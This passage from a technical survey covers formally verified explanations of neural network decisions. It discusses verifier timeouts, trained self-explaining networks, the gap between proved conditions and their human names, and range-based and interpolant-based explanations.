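The radii were tiny, at 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, whose network was not very robust. Small changes in the radius also had a large effect on explanation length. Raising it from 0.007 to 0.012 on MNIST lengthened the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels.

Bassan and colleagues checked how often two sampling-based methods, Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets), find sufficient sets. Both look for a small set of features that preserves the prediction. On CIFAR-10, 3 percent of the anchors and none of the SIS sets were sufficient within the radius. On traffic signs the figures were 17 and 6 percent, and on MNIST neither method exceeded 25 percent. Neither method is designed to guarantee the prediction for every input, so these figures don't measure how well the methods do what they were designed for. Anchors took about a second or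 less per image, but SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, more than twice as long as the method with proofs.

The method was also tested on TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway by estimating its position from a camera image. The output is a number, so "sufficient" here means that the number cannot change by more than a set amount. An explanation took 36 seconds, compared with almost two and a half hours in the published VeriX results for the same architecture. The verifiers were different, so the speedup cannot be attributed to merging alone.

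### Explanations when the verifier gives up

When a query times out, deletion keeps the feature fixed from then on, to be safe. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) shows that this works poorly on a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. With a limit of 60 seconds per query and a radius of 0.25, explaining an MNIST digit took about four hours and left 452 of the 784 pixels in the explanation. The program found no counterexamples, so it kept all 452 pixels because their queries timed out.

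Their alternative also frees the undecided features in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find because more features can vary. The program sorts the features into three groups. The invariants are those it has proved it can free, and the unknowns are those it could not settle. For each of the remaining features, called counterfactuals, it has found an input that changes the class when that feature, the invariants and the unknowns all vary. The unknowns and counterfactuals together are still a proved sufficient reason.

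The drawback is that a counterexample no longer shows that its feature is needed. An example from De Palma and colleagues illustrates this, using a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The usual procedure fails to settle feature 7, holds it fixed, and then proves that feature 8 can vary. The new procedure lets feature 7 vary and finds a counterexample involving feature 8, so it adds feature 8 to the explanation. De Palma and colleagues argue that the new result is more informative because it separates features with a known counterexample from features the verifier could not settle. That is reasonable, as long as readers don't assume that the features with counterexamples are necessary.

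On the large network, the new definition cut the time to explain a digit from four hours to 74 minutes. The explanation grew slightly, to 457 pixels, of which 207 now came with a counterexample. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, the time fell from about seven hours to under two, and the explanation contained 733 of 1,024 pixels. These are averages over only three images per dataset.

The paper also introduces FaVeX, an algorithm that reuses work between queries. Branch-and-bound can resume from the splits it made for the previous query. The search for a counterexample starts from the input that came closest to being one in the last query and changes only the newly freed feature. FaVeX tests features in batches until a single feature fails, then tests them one at a time. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units, it took 30 seconds on average, compared with 477 for binary search, and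 produced explanations of the same length.

Most of that gain came from the narrower search for counterexamples. Reusing splits helped on the small networks but not on the large ones. Binary search, which had sped up VeriX+ so much, was slower than checking features one by one on the 230,000-unit network. When more than half of the features have to stay in the explanation, few batches pass, so most batch queries are wasted.

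### Training a network to give its own reasons

All the programs so far explain a network that has already been trained, and there are limits to how much a better search can help them. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with n features, approximating the smallest reason to within a factor of roughly √n is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. They instead propose sufficient subset training (SST), which trains the network to output an explanation along with its decision.

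Alongside its prediction, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form its proposed reason S. During training, the program keeps the features in S, changes the rest, and runs the altered input through the network again. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\, L_{\text{card}}$$

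L_pred penalises wrong predictions. L_faith penalises the network when it no longer assigns the original class to the altered input, and L_card adds up the feature scores to keep S small. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms. Without L_card, the network could propose the whole input, which is always sufficient.

The kind of sufficiency the network learns depends on how the program changes the other features. The program can set them to a baseline, draw them at random, or run an adversarial attack on them within a radius. The image experiments used attacks with a radius of 0.12. The table shows the average size of S as a share of the input, and the share of test images for which an attack on the other pixels failed to change the class.

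| Method | MNIST: size / survived | CIFAR-10: size / survived | ImageNet: size / survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.5% / 80.9% |
| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.2% / 77.3% |

The ImageNet network, a standard photograph classifier called ResNet-50, produced each explanation in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while Anchors took two minutes and SIS more than four. But Anchors and SIS explained separate networks that had not been trained to resist such attacks, so the table compares networks as well as explanation methods. SST also lowered accuracy by 4.7 percent on ImageNet and 2.0 percent on CIFAR-10, and increased the ImageNet training time from about 21 hours to 80.

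The method also works on text. Bassan and colleagues trained BERT-base, a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. When a neutral mask symbol replaced the words outside S, S contained 29 percent of the input and the prediction stayed the same 98 percent of the time. When random words replaced them, S contained 50 percent of the input and the prediction stayed the same 96 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one percent in both cases.

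The network learns to propose sets that are usually sufficient, but nothing guarantees that the set for a new input is sufficient, let alone minimal. On ImageNet, attacks broke almost a fifth of the proposed sets, and the rest were shown to withstand only one kind of attack. Sets that withstand the kind of change used in training may also fail under another kind. On MNIST, when the network was trained against attacks, its sets remained sufficient only 12 percent of the time after the other pixels were set to black.

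A reason can be sufficient by accident. When ξ was close to zero, the proposed sets settled at half of the image. Bassan and colleagues think the network was keeping an arbitrary half that came from its random starting weights, and that this half happened to be enough to classify a digit. They measured sufficiency only by attacks and sampling. For a small network, a verifier could check a proposed set with a single query, and a successful check would restore the guarantee.

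### Network sizes and input types

The table shows the most demanding case for each method.

| Method | Network | Input | Time per explanation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FAME* | ResNet-2B, five convolutional layers | 32×32 colour photos | 32 minutes | Sufficient |
| Abstraction and refinement | Convolutional network with sigmoid units | 32×32 traffic signs | 2.8 hours | Sufficient, and minimal if the verifier settles every query |
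| Verifier-optimal explanations with FaVeX | 230,000 ReLU units, 17.2 million parameters | 28×28 digits, 32×32 colour photos | 1.2 to 1.8 hours | Sufficient |
| SST | ResNet-50, BERT-base | ImageNet photos, English text | About a millisecond or less | None |

All the proofs in the table hold only within a small radius. The 230,000-unit networks and ResNet-2B had also been trained to resist small changes, which tends to make proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues describe their networks as small compared with those in many real applications, and say that extending the method to other architectures depends on better verifiers. SST is the only one of these methods that has been applied to a transformer, and it provides no proofs about that network.

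Text also poses a difficulty unrelated to size, because a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues avoided this problem for a small medical-safety text classifier by varying the sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the system. They computed proved explanations in about 0.7 seconds each. The explanations contained 6.7 features on average, but each feature was a coordinate of the embedding rather than a word.

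## The gap between a proved condition and its human name

A reader given a list of embedding coordinates would rather have a description such as "the sentence asks about a medicine", but the proof covers only the coordinates, not whether that description is correct. The same problem arises when someone describes a formal explanation of an image or a hidden layer in words.

### The naming step

Call the mathematical statement in the proof the condition, Q(x), and the words that the reader gets the name, N(x). The verifier proves that the condition guarantees a class c throughout the domain D. To carry that guarantee over to the name, someone also has to show that the name implies the condition:

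$$\underbrace{\forall x \in D:\; Q(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c}_{\text{what the verifier proves}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\forall x \in D:\; N(x) \rightarrow Q(x)}_{\text{the naming step}}$$

Together, these statements imply that every input that fits the name gets class c. Without the naming step, the proof does not support the sentence the reader sees, though that sentence may still be true.

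In the example network, the condition "the first hidden unit is above 0.5" guarantees acceptance, because the second unit never outputs less than 0. The first unit outputs x1 + x2 − 1 whenever that is positive, so the condition is equivalent to x1 + x2 > 1.5. A natural name for it is "x1 and x2 are both high".

If "high" means at least 0.7, the input (0.7, 0.7, 0) fits the name. The first unit outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0, so the score is −0.1 and the network rejects the input. If "high" means at least 0.8, the first unit outputs at least 0.6 and the score is at least 0.1, so the network accepts every input that fits the name. The same is true of any cut-off above 0.75. A cut-off of 0.75 is too low, because the input (0.75, 0.75, 0) scores 0 and the network rejects it.

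When a name is narrower than its condition, the guarantee still holds for every input the name describes. The input (1, 0.6, 0) meets the condition, but its x2 is below the 0.8 needed to count as high. If all inputs are equally likely, "both at least 0.8" covers only 32 percent of the inputs that meet the condition, so the reader learns something true about fewer cases.

The condition a name describes can also guarantee the class through a different unit. If x1 and x3 are both at least 0.8, the network accepts because of its second unit, even when x2 is 0 and the first unit is off. The proof about the first unit does not cover this claim, so it needs a separate proof.

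### Pixels and sentences

The naming step was easy here because "high" was defined by a number. Suppose a minimal reason for classifying an image as a 6 consists of 180 pixels, and a person sees them as "a loop at the bottom". The condition is that those 180 pixels have exactly the values they have in this image. If the digit moves one pixel to the right, the loop is still there but many of the values change. The naming step is therefore false over the whole feature space.

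A small radius doesn't solve this problem. If nobody can see the difference between the images in the box, all of them have a loop at the bottom, including any that the network misclassifies. A single misclassified image shows that the loop does not guarantee the class. If there are none, the minimal reason is the empty set, so the loop does guarantee the class, but so does every other true description of the picture.

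*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that pixel-level explanations are at the wrong level for a human reader and leave a "knowledge gap" between person and machine. Explanations that use hidden units have a different problem. A unit that responds to hubcaps might exceed its threshold in every image with a hubcap, but nobody can prove this without a mathematical definition of "hubcap". A second network trained to detect hubcaps could serve as the definition, and a verifier could compare the unit with this detector. The proof would then be about whatever the detector responds to, and someone would still have to show that it responds to hubcaps.

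Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the general form of the problem. To prove something useful about a program that contains a network, one proves a property of the network and then a separate lemma that translates it into the terms of the original problem. They call the obstacle to this translation the embedding gap. It can arise even with a yes-or-no question. If "no" is encoded as 1 and "yes" as 0, verifiers usually let the input take any value in between, so the proof must also cover values such as 0.97, which correspond to neither answer.

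Human terms can be translated into numerical conditions for the aircraft networks of ACAS Xu. Engineers required that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The inputs are measurements of distance, angle and speed, so the engineers could write "directly ahead" and "approaching" as ranges of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues want specification languages in which users state these translations themselves, and name one prototype, Vehicle, that supports this. Such a language helps only if someone can write the translation, and nobody has written one for "there is a harbour" in a photograph.

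For text, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how often the naming step fails. One of their classifiers detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. They generated variations of each training question and enclosed each group's embeddings in a box. The condition is that an embedding lies in one of the boxes, and its name is "the user asks whether this is a robot". The boxes contained only 47.67 percent of 144,500 new variations and, for a classifier of medical questions, 28.74 percent of 11,209. Some variations may have changed the meaning, so these figures probably overstate the failures somewhat. But even after special training, the verifier could prove the right answer for only 45 percent of the boxes in the first case and 82 percent in the second.

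A named explanation is also wrong if the input meets the proved condition but the name doesn't fit it. A language model asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If the rephrased sentence's embedding fell inside a verified box, the proof would guarantee that the network gives the wrong answer.

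Casadio and colleagues also asked two people to judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. Each judge thought most alterations preserved the correct label, but the two often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Before anyone could prove that a formal condition matches its human name, they would have to decide whose use of the words counts.

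### Why the same computation can explain or baffle

An adversarial image usually keeps its human name while its class changes. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, start from the fact that the search for such an image is the same as the search for a counterfactual explanation. In both cases, a program looks for the closest input x′ that gets a different class:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y$$

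A counterfactual explanation of a loan decision might be that the bank would have approved the applicant at an income of £45,000. The same method applied to a photograph yields faint noise that changes the predicted class for no apparent reason. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed this kind of explanation, noticed its similarity to adversarial attacks and offered two ways to tell them apart. Adversarial attacks, they said, use unsuitable distance measures that spread small changes over many features, and they produce images that could not really occur.

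Browne and Swift argue that an explanation can't be told apart from an adversarial example by how concentrated the change is or by whether it could really occur. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and that change is as concentrated as a change to someone's income, yet it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also occur in the real world, since they still work when printed and photographed. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the features mean, concluding that "there can be no explanation without semantics". A person knows what an income is and why a bank might care about it, whereas the redness of one pixel has no bearing on whether a picture shows a building.

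*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) objects to equating the two, because only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A perfect classifier would have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples. Attacks are also possible when the features have names that people understand. In the paper's loan example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

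This corrects the claim of equivalence, but most of the argument still holds. Whether an input is misclassified depends on its true label, which usually comes from human judgement, and Freiesleben himself agrees that the difference is semantic. The two searches also often produce similar results. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent, and give upper bounds on how much their results can differ.

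Formal explanations inherit the problem, since a proof about pixels can be just as rigorous as one about income and debt.

### Whether hidden layers can supply names

Browne and Swift think the problem can be solved if researchers can discover what hidden units mean. Otherwise, they write, "we concede defeat". They imagine explaining that an image was labelled "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car".

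Walid Saba argues in Communications of the ACM that we should accept that neural networks cannot be explained, because their neurons cannot have meanings. In his view, which draws on Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks, meaning requires reversible composition, so one must be able to take a compound apart and recover the components that produced it. A logical formula allows this because its structure is still visible, but a neuron adds up its inputs and keeps only the total. An output of 0.87 could come from infinitely many combinations of two inputs and two weights.

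A trained network's weights are fixed and known, but different inputs can still give a unit the same output. In the example network, the first unit outputs 0.5 for every input with x1 + x2 = 1.5. This doesn't prevent us from naming the unit's condition. The name "income above £40,000" also fits infinitely many possible applicants, and nobody can recover an applicant's exact income from it. The naming step requires every input that fits the name to meet the condition, which is possible even if the unit discards a great deal of information.

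It is also doubtful that networks discard as much as Saba assumes. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer language model with randomly chosen starting weights, different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, and that this remains true after training. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the states at one layer by trying candidate words one position at a time.

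That result covers text made from a finite vocabulary and requires smooth activation functions, so it does not extend to ReLU networks with continuous inputs. The example network turns both units off for (0, 0, 0) and for (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), so nobody could tell these inputs apart from its hidden layer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only when restricted to real inputs, because several of their components are not invertible in general. Someone who knows which prompt produced a state still cannot infer from that what a particular coordinate of the state means.

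Some researchers reply more directly by looking for what the components mean. Browne and Swift describe a neuron that Chris Olah and colleagues found to respond to many kinds of sports balls, and another that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Single neurons may be the wrong place to look, since a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, can be just as meaningful. In the example network, neither hidden unit settles the decision alone, but their sum is above 0.5 exactly when the network accepts. Including directions makes the search much larger, because a layer has infinitely many of them.

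*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviews nine papers that connect such internal patterns to human concepts. Six of them mention concept activation vectors, which are directions that researchers associate with a concept such as "striped". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the sign of each concept's activation to search for minimal sets of named concepts that suffice for a class. This answers the objection that hidden layers can have no meaning, but it does not prove that the names are correct, because a positive activation is a numerical condition and its link to the concept comes from examples.

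The claim that suitable names exist in general is a conjecture. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state it as the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that the algorithms networks learn in order to handle new data are understandable to humans. They argue that research into networks' internal workings cannot succeed unless this is true. Finding a few directions with clear meanings makes the conjecture more plausible, but does not show that the conditions used in a particular proof have suitable names.

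### What an explanation requires of its parts

How much an explanation loses without names depends on what counts as an explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) summarises the main philosophical accounts. The oldest, the deductive-nomological model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, treats an explanation as a deduction from general laws and particular facts. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow follows from the length of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry.

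Formal explanations closely resemble the deductive-nomological model of explanation. The example network accepts every input with x1 and x2 equal to 1, and this applicant has those values, so the network accepts the applicant. Formal explanations also share some of the model's problems. A deduction remains valid if we add an irrelevant fact about the weather, though requiring a minimal set of facts removes such extras. We can also deduce the length of a pole from its shadow, but the shadow hardly explains why the pole is that long. Constraints between features can produce superfluous reasons with much the same fault.

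Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that Hempel's model of explanation fits neural networks. Hempel's laws connect general predicates, whereas a list of a network's weights states particular facts about one artefact. A proved sufficient reason is more general, because it covers infinitely many inputs, but it still concerns a single network. Hempel also required every premise to be true, so on his account an inaccurate name can make an explanation fail. For example, the law-like premise becomes false if someone replaces "x1 + x2 is above 1.5" with "x1 and x2 are both at least 0.7".

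Páez also argues that nobody can check which parameters a network is using in its hidden layers, since many different settings perform equally well. That may limit what one can infer from a network's behaviour, but a verifier reads the weights of one particular network directly.

A causal-mechanistic explanation must identify the parts that produce a result and how they work together, and each of its elements must match a real part. Páez thinks neural networks can't be explained this way because a calculation involves no physical interactions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think networks are well suited to such explanations because researchers can change any activation and observe the effect. They say a faithful explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The condition on the first unit refers to a real step in the example network, whether or not the unit has a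 name. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an activation as a representation only if it corresponds appropriately to some feature of the input, so calling a unit a hubcap detector is an additional claim.

Philip Kitcher argues that explanations promote understanding by bringing many cases under a few patterns. Lists of pixels do badly by this standard, since the exact values that determine the network's decision on one image will almost never recur in another, while "a closed loop" could apply to thousands of images. On pragmatic accounts, what an explanation must provide depends on who is asking and why. Schuster and Boge defend a pluralist view, that different kinds of explanation suit different purposes. This seems right for formal explanations too, as long as the reader knows which statement has been proved.

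### Features that already have names

The naming argument is weak for a table whose columns are income, debt and age. If the income column really records income, "income is £30,000" states the condition in ordinary words, and no further proof is needed to explain the network's behaviour. But readers often take a named feature as evidence about the outcome, and that can be wrong even when both the name and the proof are correct.

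Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical association with the outcome, but helps a model remove noise from a feature that has one. For instance, a disease may be associated with blood pressure but not with age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need age to tell whether a reading is unusual.

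In one of their examples, the outcome Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X2 is an unrelated number between −3 and 3, and X1 = Y − X2. A model that adds the two features recovers Y every time. The best possible model using X1 alone is right two-thirds of the time, and the best using X2 alone is right half the time.

Suppose that x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, so the sum is 1. Fixing only x1 does not guarantee this class, because x2 could be −3, making the sum −1. Fixing only x2 does not guarantee it either, because x1 could be 0. The only minimal sufficient reason is therefore {1,2}, and x2 is a necessary feature. Both alternative inputs can occur, so restricting the domain to realistic inputs makes no difference.

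A formal explanation that lists x2 is correct, because the model depends on x2. But a doctor who concludes that x2 is a sign of the disease would be mistaken. So would a patient who tries to change the outcome by changing x2, because x1 would change by an equal and opposite amount, leaving the sum the same. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use a protected attribute only to cancel its effect on other features. An auditor who finds the attribute in a sufficient reason still has to find out how the model uses it.

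Their criticism covers SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, all of which can assign importance to suppressors. It is unclear how often this misleads people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which tested explanation methods on artificial data, says the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Doing without names, or without certainty

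Some users don't need a human name for a condition. An engineer can test "the first hidden unit is above 0.5" directly, retrain the network, and use the verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds. Schuster and Boge note that people debugging a model want details that are faithful to it, while someone deciding whether to trust a prediction usually needs something simpler. Páez defines understanding by successful use, which includes being able to repair or improve a system. By that standard, a condition without a name can provide understanding.

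Debugging often still requires human names, though. If an explanation consists of pixels in the corner of a photograph, the proof doesn't show whether they are a watermark or a legitimate clue. The engineer has to recognise them as a watermark before deciding that the network has learned the wrong thing.

A name may also be good enough if it is right most of the time. In the example network, the name that failed was "x1 and x2 are both at least 0.7". If all inputs that fit this name are equally likely, 17 in 18 also meet the proved condition, so the proof guarantees that the network accepts at least 94.4 percent of them. The network accepts 98.3 percent, because its second unit leads it to accept some of the inputs that don't meet the condition. For many purposes the name would be a good explanation, provided that the reader also gets the percentage.

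The percentage depends on who applies. If x3 is always 0, the second unit no longer contributes and acceptance falls to 94.4 percent. If x1 and x2 also both lie between 0.7 and 0.75, acceptance falls to zero, although all of these applicants fit the name. For photographs, nobody can calculate such a percentage from the network alone, because it depends on which pictures people would say show a harbour. It has to be estimated from labelled examples, and the estimate applies only to pictures like those.

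## Larger input units and more general conditions

Sufficient reasons for images are hard to name partly because they fix single pixels at exact values. Some methods use larger units or looser conditions. These conditions still describe the input itself, so a verifier can prove that they guarantee the class.

### Regions of an image

Bassan and Katz divide the pixels into regions, which they call bundles, before the search begins. Their program then runs deletion on whole regions. It lets all the pixels in a region vary simultaneously and independently over all their possible values, and checks whether the class can change. The pixels in the remaining regions form an ordinary sufficient reason, so the guarantee is as strong as before.

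The explanation may no longer be minimal in pixels, though. If one pixel in a region has to stay fixed, the whole region does, so the explanation has fewer parts but usually more pixels. Suppose that x2 and x3 form one bundle in the example network and x1 forms another. Neither bundle is sufficient for accepting (1,1,1), so the explanation contains the entire input, even though {1,2} would be enough. If x1 and x2 form a bundle instead, that bundle is sufficient and the grouping adds no unnecessary inputs to the explanation.

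The result therefore depends on how the regions are drawn. Bassan and Katz used the segmentation algorithm quickshift, which groups nearby pixels of similar brightness without using the classifier. A region's edge may follow a sleeve or the stroke of a digit, but only because the brightness changes there.

The tests used networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units and the 100 images from each dataset on which the network was least confident. Each run had a one-hour limit. The last column compares the number of pixels in the explanation with a lower bound on the size of the smallest reason.

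| Images | Search over | Finished in an hour | Average seconds | Pixels, relative to lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 | 1.61 |
| Digits | regions | 100% | 115.3 | 5.13 |
| Clothing | pixels | 100% | 140.8 | 1.23 |
| Clothing | regions | 100% | 119.6 | 1.62 |

Using regions made the search at least 28 times as fast on digits but saved little time on clothing. The figure of 5.13 is probably too high a measure of how much longer the explanations became, because when the program works with regions, its lower bound counts only one pixel for a region that can change the class, even if the smallest reason needs many pixels from it.

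Bassan and Katz say, based on sample pictures, that the region-based explanations are easier to understand. A few patches are easier to understand than hundreds of scattered pixels. But every pixel in a patch is still fixed at its exact value, so even if a patch looks like a sleeve, the explanation's guarantee does not cover sleeves with different pixel values.

### Ranges instead of exact values

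Exact values are also a problem in tables of data. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, point out that "the patient's height is 1.825 m" tells a reader less than "the height is between 1.75 m and 1.84 m". Their inflated explanations start from a minimal sufficient reason S and give each feature i in S a set of allowed values E_i, which includes its value in the instance. The proof then has to show that

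$$\forall x \in D:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i \in E_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

Each set must also be as large as possible, given the others.

One example is a classifier that grades students. The final score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted sum of 0.3 times the quiz mark, 0.6 times the exam mark and 0.1 times the homework mark. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. For a student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project, the quiz and project marks form a minimal sufficient reason for the B. The inflated version guarantees a B for any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8. This shows that a worse quiz mark would not have mattered, and roughly where the grade would change. The upper limits are slightly too low because the program widened the ranges in steps of 0.2. The project mark could in fact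 be anything from 7 up to, but not including, 9.

In the example network, {1,2} is a minimal sufficient reason for accepting (1,1,1). With x1 = 1, the score is x2 + x3 − 0.5, so any x2 above 0.5 is enough even if x3 is 0. The exact condition "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" therefore widens to "x1 = 1 and x2 > 0.5", after which x1 can't be widened. If the program widens x1 first, it gets "x1 > 0.5 and x2 = 1" instead. Kolárik and colleagues note this weakness of the step-by-step method, which tends to give the widest ranges to the features it handles first and leave little room for the rest. A more balanced choice is "x1 > 0.75 and x2 ≥ 0.75".

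The hitting-set duality between reasons and contrastive explanations still holds after this change. A contrastive explanation can also have ranges, which limit the new values of the features that change. Izza and colleagues prove that such an explanation must share at least one feature with every inflated reason, and that the two ranges for that feature cannot overlap. Otherwise, some input would fit both explanations and have to belong to two classes.

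They tested the method on random forests, which classify by a vote among decision trees. A forest compares each feature with a limited number of thresholds, so the program only has to try the intervals between them. The method widened the explanations on 35 of 38 datasets. The other three have only yes-or-no features, which can't be widened without freeing them. An explanation took 7 seconds on average, but 144 seconds on one medical dataset, where finding the minimal reason alone took 0.8 seconds.

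Neural networks have no such list of thresholds, so every step can require another verifier call. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) replaces the steps with an optimisation problem. For the lower limit on x2 in the example network, a solver would find the largest x2 that still allows a rejection when x1 = 1, which is 0.5. The program then sets the limit just above 0.5.

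One decision can have many inflated explanations, so someone has to choose which to show. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, choose the one with the broadest coverage and argue that it is the "most likely to seem sensible". In the example network, "x1 > 0.75 and x2 ≥ 0.75" covers a sixteenth of the feature space, and no other set of ranges around (1,1,1) covers more, though some cover as much. The method applies to tree ensembles and relies on MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many constraints in a list as they can.

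### Formulas taken from a proof

Ranges limit each feature separately, so they always describe a box. But in the example network, x1 and x2 guarantee acceptance whenever x1 + x2 > 1.5, which is a triangle, and the largest box inside it covers only half of its area. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, remove the restriction to boxes. A space explanation is any logical formula φ about the features that guarantees the class:

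$$\forall x \in D:\; \varphi(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

Sufficient reasons and inflated explanations are special cases of this definition. To find more general formulas, Labbaf and colleagues use the proof that a solver produces when it shows that the instance cannot get another class. For the example network at (1,1,1), the method could work like this:

1. The program writes down two sets of statements. Set A says that x1, x2 and x3 are all 1. Set B describes the network and the allowed values, and says that the output is "reject".
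2. The solver proves that A and B contradict each other. Because ReLU(z) is never less than z, B implies that 2x1 + x2 + x3 is at most 2.5. According to A, the same sum is 4.
3. From the proof, the program extracts a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only variables that appear in both. Here it could be 2x1 + x2 + x3 > 2.5.

Logicians call such a formula a Craig interpolant. No input that satisfies the formula can be rejected, because the formula contradicts B. The instance satisfies it because A implies the formula.

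The proof allows more than one formula. Any threshold between 2.5 and 4 would separate A from B, and a lower threshold covers more inputs. At 4, the formula covers only the instance itself. Labbaf and colleagues compared several algorithms for choosing the formula. In larger networks, the solver usually has to consider different combinations of active and inactive ReLU units, and the formula can contain many inequalities.

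Their main test used a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical features and has one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives averages over 303 patients. A feature counts as relaxed if the explanation does not fix it at its exact value. An explanation's length is the number of equalities and inequalities it contains.

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Length | Solver calls | Seconds |
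|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Formula from the proof | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The formula took the least time because it needs only one proof, but it was by far the longest. A second program can remove inequalities that the guarantee doesn't need, which cut the average length from 51 to 6.4 but took about 8 seconds. But for a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, the formulas had 209 inequalities, and the program could not shorten them for all 50 test images within two hours. One of the algorithms produced formulas with more than 67,000 inequalities.

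Labbaf and colleagues also compared how their program and VeriX scale. As they enlarged the images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX slowed down sharply but their program did not. Adding hidden layers slowed their program more than it slowed VeriX. They attribute this to their general-purpose solver, which has no special techniques for neural networks.

A formula can reveal relationships that ranges cannot. Labbaf and colleagues showed some of these by holding all but two features at a patient's values and extracting a formula for the remaining pair. They say that some of the relationships resemble real-world phenomena, and give the example of a patient whose predicted risk is high with increasing age and decreasing blood pressure. The blood pressure result is surprising because doctors usually treat high blood pressure as the risk factor. The formula correctly describes what the network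 does for patients who share this patient's other values, but a doctor might take it as a reason to distrust the network.

### Whether sufficient reasons are abduction

Labbaf and colleagues also object to the name "abductive explanation". They write that the term abduction "is misused", because abduction in general is not restricted to the values of a particular instance. Kolárik and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, repeat the complaint. In their definition, taken from program verification, an abductive solution can be any formula that is consistent with the background theory and, together with it, implies the observation. For example, if the theory is x > 0 and the observation is x + y > 0, then y ≥ 0 is a solution.

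In 2026, Marques-Silva called this a "disconcerting qualm" and set out to show that sufficient reasons do fit a standard definition of logic-based abduction. In that definition, a solution consists of hypotheses from a given list, which here are the instance's feature values. It must satisfy two requirements:

- The chosen hypotheses must be consistent with the theory, here the network. They always are, because the instance itself satisfies all of them.
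- The hypotheses and the theory must together imply the observation, here the class. This is exactly what it means for the set of features to be sufficient.

Marques-Silva is therefore right that a minimal sufficient reason is a minimal solution to an abduction problem. An example from Kolárik and colleagues supports him. They list y = 10 as another solution to their problem about x and y, so even their broader definition allows a condition that fixes a variable at one value. A fairer criticism is that sufficient reasons use abduction narrowly. The solution y ≥ 0 covers far more cases than y = 10, just as "x2 > 0.5" covers more than "x2 = 1". Marques-Silva himself lists wider conditions among the useful extensions of the original definition.

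### Coverage and readability

The example network shows how much coverage each kind of condition gains. The percentages assume that all inputs are equally likely.

| Condition that guarantees acceptance | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 0% |
| x1 = 1 and x2 > 0.5 | 0% |
| x1 > 0.75 and x2 ≥ 0.75 | 6.3% |
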